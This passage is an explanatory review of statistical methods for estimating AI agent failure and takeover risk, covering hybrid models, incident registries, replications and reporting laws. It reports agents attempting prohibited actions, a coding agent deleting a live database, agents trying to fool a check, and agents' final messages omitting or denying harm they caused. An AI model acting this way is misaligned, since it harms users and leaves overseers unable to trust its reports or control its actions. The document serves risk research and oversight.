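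*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* defends explicit models but concedes that one expert may say 15% where another says 80%. Its model has no hazard rate. It follows an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six steps. The steps include that people can build AI systems that plan and understand their situation, that they have strong incentives to do so, that systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do, and that people deploy power-seeking ones anyway. The user enters a probability for each step, given the earlier ones, and the model multiplies them. Among experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, the median result was 9.15%.

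Such a chain can show which step people disagree about, but small disagreements about each step compound into large ones about the total. Six steps give a total probability of 1.6% at 50% each, about 9% at 67%, and 26% at 80%. Sceptics also object that arguments which are "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive" often fail in unexpected ways, and changing the steps' probabilities doesn't answer that objection. The chain also has no timeline, so it can't distinguish a pause at the start of a takeoff from one at month 17.

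The best argument for hazard-rate models is that some policies already depend on a hazard rate. For example, the AI Futures Project's proposal would let each company impose at most a 1% risk of catastrophe per month. No one could tell from experience in time whether a company was complying. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 months without a takeover to establish with 95% confidence that a constant rate was below 1%, and the takeoff in these models lasts 18 months. A developer can estimate the hazard rate of a single agent run by repeating the run thousands of times, but assessors of takeover risk would have to rely on a model. The model's most important input would be the amount by which safety research reduces the hazard, which is also the input Gan most wants researchers to measure.

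## Combining the two kinds of model and the data this needs

For AI agent failures less extreme than a takeover, developers can test individual agents and count how many are in use, and a hybrid model can combine both kinds of data. Engineers and epidemiologists have developed several hybrid designs, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### Ten million deployments

The simplest hybrid sorts deployments into groups and multiplies the risk of one deployment in each group by the number of deployments:

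$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_g N_g\,p_g$$

The exposure $N_g$ comes from usage records, and the yearly risk $p_g$ from tests or histories of individual deployments. The formula gives the right average total even if failures are correlated, provided that $p_g$ accounts for bad years, but it doesn't give the chance of a bad year. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, considers $N$ agents that each have a probability $F$ of causing an effect outside their permitted scope. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one does so can be anywhere between $F$ and the smaller of $NF$ and 1. For 100,000 agents with $F$ = 1 in 10,000, independence gives a chance above 99.99%, while dependence allows anything from 0.01% to 100%.

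Suppose companies run 10 million deployments of AI agents. In 1% of them the agent has high privileges, such as the power to delete records or make payments, and a severe failure has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. In the rest it is 1 in 10 million. The expected number of severe failures is

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 9{,}900{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 10 + 0.99 \approx 11$$

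Now add a shared fault with a 2% chance of occurring in any year, which raises the risk of the high-privilege deployments to 1 in 100 for that year. A year with the fault has about 1,001 failures, so the mean becomes

$$0.98 \times 11 + 0.02 \times 1{,}001 \approx 31$$

Forty-nine years in fifty have about 11 failures and one has about 1,000, so no typical year is close to this mean. The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 139.

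The five inputs come from different sources, and some are much less certain than others. In the table, the ranges for the two ordinary risks are 95% Poisson intervals calculated from one year of complete incident reports. The other ranges are invented but not extreme.

| Input | Source | Range | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with high privileges, 1% | Permission records | 0.9% to 1.1% | 28 to 34 |
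| Their ordinary risk, 1 in 10,000 | Ten reported failures | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400 | 26 to 39 |
| Risk of the rest, 1 in 10 million | One reported failure | 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1.8 million | 30 to 35 |
| Yearly chance of the shared fault, 2% | Judgement, list of shared components | 0.5% to 8% | 16 to 90 |
| Risk during the fault, 1 in 100 | Simulations of the fault | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | 21 to 51 |

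Most of the error in the mean comes from uncertainty about the chance of the shared fault, and a few years of records would hardly reduce that uncertainty. The size of the bad year depends on the last row and ranges from about 500 to 2,000 failures. Better estimates of the ordinary risks are the easiest to get, but they would improve neither figure much.

A single customer's risk depends mostly on the deployment's privileges. With the shared fault included, the yearly risk of a high-privilege deployment is about 3 in 10,000, roughly 3,000 times that of other deployments. The average over all deployments, 3 in a million, is far from the risk of either group.

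### Switching to individuals when numbers are small

The example assumes that the fault hits every high-privilege deployment at once. If it spread from one agent to the next, the early stages, when few agents are affected, would depend heavily on chance. *MEmilio* (2026), a paper on software for simulating epidemics, describes a hybrid model for this situation. It follows individuals while cases are few and switches to equations once there are enough cases for the randomness to average out.

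The modeller has to choose a threshold, the number of cases at which to switch between the two kinds of model. In *A hybrid stochastic-deterministic approach to explore multiple infection and evolution in HIV*, a threshold of zero gives the ordinary equations, and a very high one gives a fully random simulation that can be extremely slow. According to *Multiscale modelling of birth–death processes*, a fairly low threshold is often enough for estimating whether an outbreak dies out, but modelling random cycles may require a higher one.

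A low threshold can be enough, as in the compromised fleet where each agent passes the problem to 1.2 others on average. An outbreak there dies out about 2% of the time once ten agents are compromised, and about 0.05% of the time once twenty are. A modeller who wants only the chance of a large outbreak could therefore simulate individual agents until about twenty are compromised, then switch to an equation.

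Switching also requires translating one model into the other. *Integrating Machine Learning with Hybrid and Surrogate Models to Accelerate Multiscale Modeling* warns that modellers can't simply copy the infection rate from a network of individuals into the equations, because it has a different meaning there. In the opposite direction, equations produce fractions of people, and *Integrating Agent-Based and Compartmental Models for Infectious Disease Modeling* reports discrepancies when modellers turn these back into whole individuals. If an equation puts 0.3 compromised agents in each of ten companies, rounding gives zero, although the expected total is three. Rounding up at random 30% of the time preserves the average, but the equation still doesn't record which agents had high privileges.

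Modellers can also divide a problem by place instead of time. *Hybrid metapopulation agent-based epidemiological models for efficient insight on the individual scale* (2024) describes hybrids that simulate individuals in one region and use equations for its neighbours. For AI agents, a modeller could simulate the 100,000 high-privilege deployments individually and use equations for the other 9.9 million. This is sound if the modeller knows how often failures pass between the two groups.

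Neither version works if a few individuals stay important after the population has grown, as the coordinators may have in the attack on Hugging Face. A modeller then has to model those individuals separately throughout, as in a mean-field game with major players.

### Fast stand-ins for slow simulations

Some simulations, such as Dave and colleagues' AI market, are too slow to run a million times. A common remedy is to fit a simple formula, called a surrogate, to a limited number of runs and use it to predict the results of further runs almost instantly.

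Surrogates are least reliable for rare disasters, the events that matter most here. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) notes that they typically fail to capture the tail of the distribution. Suppose a simulation's damage score follows a standard normal distribution, and a surrogate understates every score by 10%. The chance of a score above 1 falls only from 16% to 13%, but the chance of a disaster scoring above 4 falls from 32 in a million to about 4 in a million.

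*Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) adds local surrogates to a global one that covers the whole range of inputs, but notes that accuracy still depends heavily on the number and quality of the first runs. If none of those runs comes close to a disaster, the surrogate's estimates for that region are extrapolations. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods that deliberately err on the high side and suggests research to strengthen their guarantees.

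A better use of a surrogate is to find out which inputs matter. The 2021 study on sensitivity fits its surrogate to the failure probability itself, as a function of the uncertain inputs, then calculates how much of the variation in that probability each input explains. A modestly accurate surrogate is often enough for this. A modeller could then use the slow runs to study the most important inputs, and use splitting to reach the rare failures in the full simulation.

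### Borrowing data from similar groups

A developer may have plenty of data on agents that write code and almost none on agents that manage prescriptions. Separate estimates would be very noisy for the prescription agents, and a single estimate would ignore real differences between the groups. A hierarchical model is a compromise that treats each group's risk as a draw from a common distribution. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) suggests this approach for paint defects in ships' compartments. The defects are too rare to model each compartment separately, so the paper suggests pooling compartments of the same type across ships.

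In a simple version for failures, the estimated risk of group $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{k_i + \alpha}{n_i + \beta}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of failures in $n_i$ deployment-years, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ summarise what the other groups have in common. Suppose the others suggest a risk of 1 in 10,000, with the weight of 10,000 deployment-years of data, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10{,}000$. A new group with no failures in 2,000 deployment-years gets an estimate of 1 in 12,000 instead of zero. A group with 200 failures in 200,000 gets about 1 in 1,045, close to its own record of 1 in 1,000.

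Borrowing information across groups can improve accuracy. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) predicts surface roughness for seven tools. Partial pooling had a total squared error 25% lower than separate models for each tool and 6% lower than one model for all the tools.

Pooling can also hide the most dangerous group. If a group has two failures in 2,000 deployment-years, its own record gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the formula gives 1 in 4,000. The lower estimate is sensible if the two failures were bad luck, but a serious mistake if the group has unusually high privileges. *Slamming the sham* (2019) describes the general problem, which is that pooling raises low estimates and lowers high ones when the data are noisy and the model omits a real pattern. The modeller should therefore pool prescription agents with other high-privilege agents, not with all agents.

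When a group has very little data, the result depends mostly on the modeller's prior assumptions, as *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) acknowledges for expensive electrical components. Pooling data across groups also cannot provide the probability of a shared fault that no group has experienced.

### The agent's attempt and the environment's response

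Bouke's October 2026 paper also offers a way to estimate the risk of a single agent run. The model divides a run into attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task within its permitted scope (with probability $s$), stop safely ($g$), or cause an effect outside its scope ($e$). Otherwise it continues. The last of these probabilities is a product:

$$e = a\,b$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the agent tries something outside its scope, and $b$ is the probability that the environment fails to stop it. If these probabilities stay constant and nothing else ends the run, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within $K$ attempts is

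$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right], \qquad h = s+g+e$$

Suppose the task is impossible, so $s = 0$. At each attempt the agent has a 2% chance of trying something out of scope, the environment blocks half of these tries, and the agent has a 1% chance of stopping safely. Then $e$ and $g$ are both 1%, and an agent with unlimited attempts has a 50% chance of eventually causing an out-of-scope effect. A limit of five attempts lowers this chance to 4.8%. With unlimited attempts, the chance would be 10% if the probability of a safe stop were raised to 9%, and 100% if the agent never stopped safely.

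The separation is useful for a hybrid model because developers mainly influence $a$ and $g$ through training, while the companies that run agents mainly influence $b$ through permissions and isolation. But Bouke warns that the parts are not independent. An agent that is blocked may try more often or give up, so multiplying $a$ from one setting by $b$ from another can be misleading. Agents that know how many attempts remain may also behave differently, so results for one limit may not carry over to another.

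Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to find out whether anyone publishes the necessary data. In 13 of the incidents the agent continued instead of stopping, and five reports did not mention stopping. Nine reports left it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted scope. None gave the number of blocked attempts before the successful one, so nobody can estimate $b$ from them.

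The evaluations were designed to produce data, but they weren't much better. Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing. None released everything needed to estimate the full model. One of the few studies that counted both attempts and successes found that an agent tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment blocked the agent in about half of the runs where it tried.

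Bouke also reports that the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of the 22 incidents. This is weak evidence that environments are usually permissive, because blocked attempts rarely lead to incident reports. The audit has other limits. Its questions come from the auditor's own model, and when a second reader checked whether each task had been possible, the two readings agreed in only 55% of incidents.

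In the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Counting agent runs is therefore a poor way to measure exposure unless we also count how many agents had tasks they couldn't complete.

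### 487 records and 108 replications

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems that became public between 2022 and 2026. It is useful for drawing up a list of scenarios because it records how each event happened. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test, involve one.

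The registry can't supply failure rates, as Kumar and colleagues say, because it has no count of the agents that ran without incident. Its proportions can also mislead. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share mostly reflects how many security researchers published demonstrations, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those on assistants. However, researchers' demonstrations and disclosures make up nearly all the records on assistants, so the difference does not show that autonomy is dangerous.

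Much of the data a hybrid model would need is also missing. The agent's access to tools is unknown for all 487 records, and 390 have no information on whether safeguards worked. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built 108 offline replications of reported incidents, nearly all with a control version that removed only the hazard blamed in the report. In one incident, a coding agent at the company Replit deleted a live database. In the replication, running the software's tests wipes the live database, and in the control, the tests use a temporary one. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of control sessions. These are not failure rates in ordinary use, which also depend on how often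 such hazards occur. Only usage data can provide that frequency, while the replications help to estimate how often a hazard leads to harm. If one session in 100,000 contained such a hazard and the agent caused harm in a quarter of those sessions, the rate would be 2.5 per million sessions.

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. This supports grouping deployments by what the agent can reach and what it has to do, as in the example with 10 million deployments. The main comparison covers only five recent models, so the choice of model may matter more in general. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that these five did not.

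Twelve replications never produced the harm, even after the researchers revised them and tried other models. For seven of these, the reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so the researchers had to guess at the rest. In the other five, no model took the reported step. A failed replication leaves the cause unconfirmed, but it does not show that the report is false.

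The agent's own account can't supply the missing information, because it may leave out the harm. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request.

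### What reporting laws will supply

Three laws will produce more incident reports, mostly about the worst cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so few reports are likely before then. The European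 Commission has a separate template for incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

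New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

These definitions would miss important events. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would not count as loss of control under California's definition. It might count as deception, but only if the agents' efforts to fool a check had materially increased catastrophic risk.

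In the example with 10 million deployments, the laws would help to count severe failures, at least those that meet a legal definition. They would leave most of the other inputs unknown:

- **Exposure.** An incident report doesn't say how many similar deployments ran without harm or how many of them had high privileges.
- **Near misses.** The EU's definition requires actual harm, and California's makes an exception only for deception. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries have them.
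- **Logs.** The Commission's template initially asks what went wrong and the likely cause. Researchers who want to replicate an incident would also need the conversation and tool outputs that came before the harm.
- **Shared components.** The EU template identifies a product by its database number and software version. Two products with different numbers may still depend on the same model or software package.

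Near misses are valuable because they are more common than failures, which makes a change in their rate easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose agents make 1,000 out-of-scope attempts a year and the environment blocks 990. If attempts doubled the next year and the environment blocked the same share, failures would rise from 10 to 20. That rise could be chance, but the rise from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 could not.

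Nobody knows what share of incidents the new laws will reveal, but aviation shows that high coverage is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, which combine a main source with at least ten others.

With several sources, statisticians can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents they all missed. If one source records 60 incidents, another records 40, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is $60 \times 40 / 20 = 120$, of which 40 appear in neither. This works only if the sources are independent. Companies and journalists are both more likely to notice dramatic incidents, so the overlap between their records would be too large and the estimate too low. For a similar reason,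 Kumar and colleagues decline to use the duplicates in their registry to estimate how many incidents are missing.

### Objections to collecting more

Logs of AI agents can contain private messages, medical details, passwords and trade secrets. Removing names is not enough to protect this information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A central store of such logs would also attract thieves. A public list of which companies depend on which software would help insurers find shared risks, but it would show attackers where one fault could do the most damage. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even their registry, which leaves out new attack code, could make research on vulnerabilities easier to find.

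Companies may also report less if reports can lead to fines. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible. America's aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. A company might still use a confidential system to keep embarrassing failures from the public, so voluntary reporting is a poor substitute for a legal duty to report serious harm.

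More reports also take more work to read. A regulator that received a report of every blocked attempt might, like Cebrian and colleagues' simulated regulator, overlook the few that mattered. Automatic monitoring can't replace reports from people. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitoring software reported 38% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

These objections apply much more strongly to collecting logs than to collecting counts. A regulator could learn the exposure in the example from a quarterly table showing how many deployments have each level of privilege, how many attempts the environment blocked, and how many deployments depend on each major model. No conversations would have to leave the company. The developer could keep the full logs for a fixed period so that investigators could examine them after a serious incident, and the regulator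 could keep the figures on shared models confidential.

Even counts can reveal something about a customer if a group is small, for example if only one hospital in a region lets an agent change prescriptions. The regulator would have to merge small groups before publishing the figures, and merging them could hide the differences in risk that a hybrid model needs.
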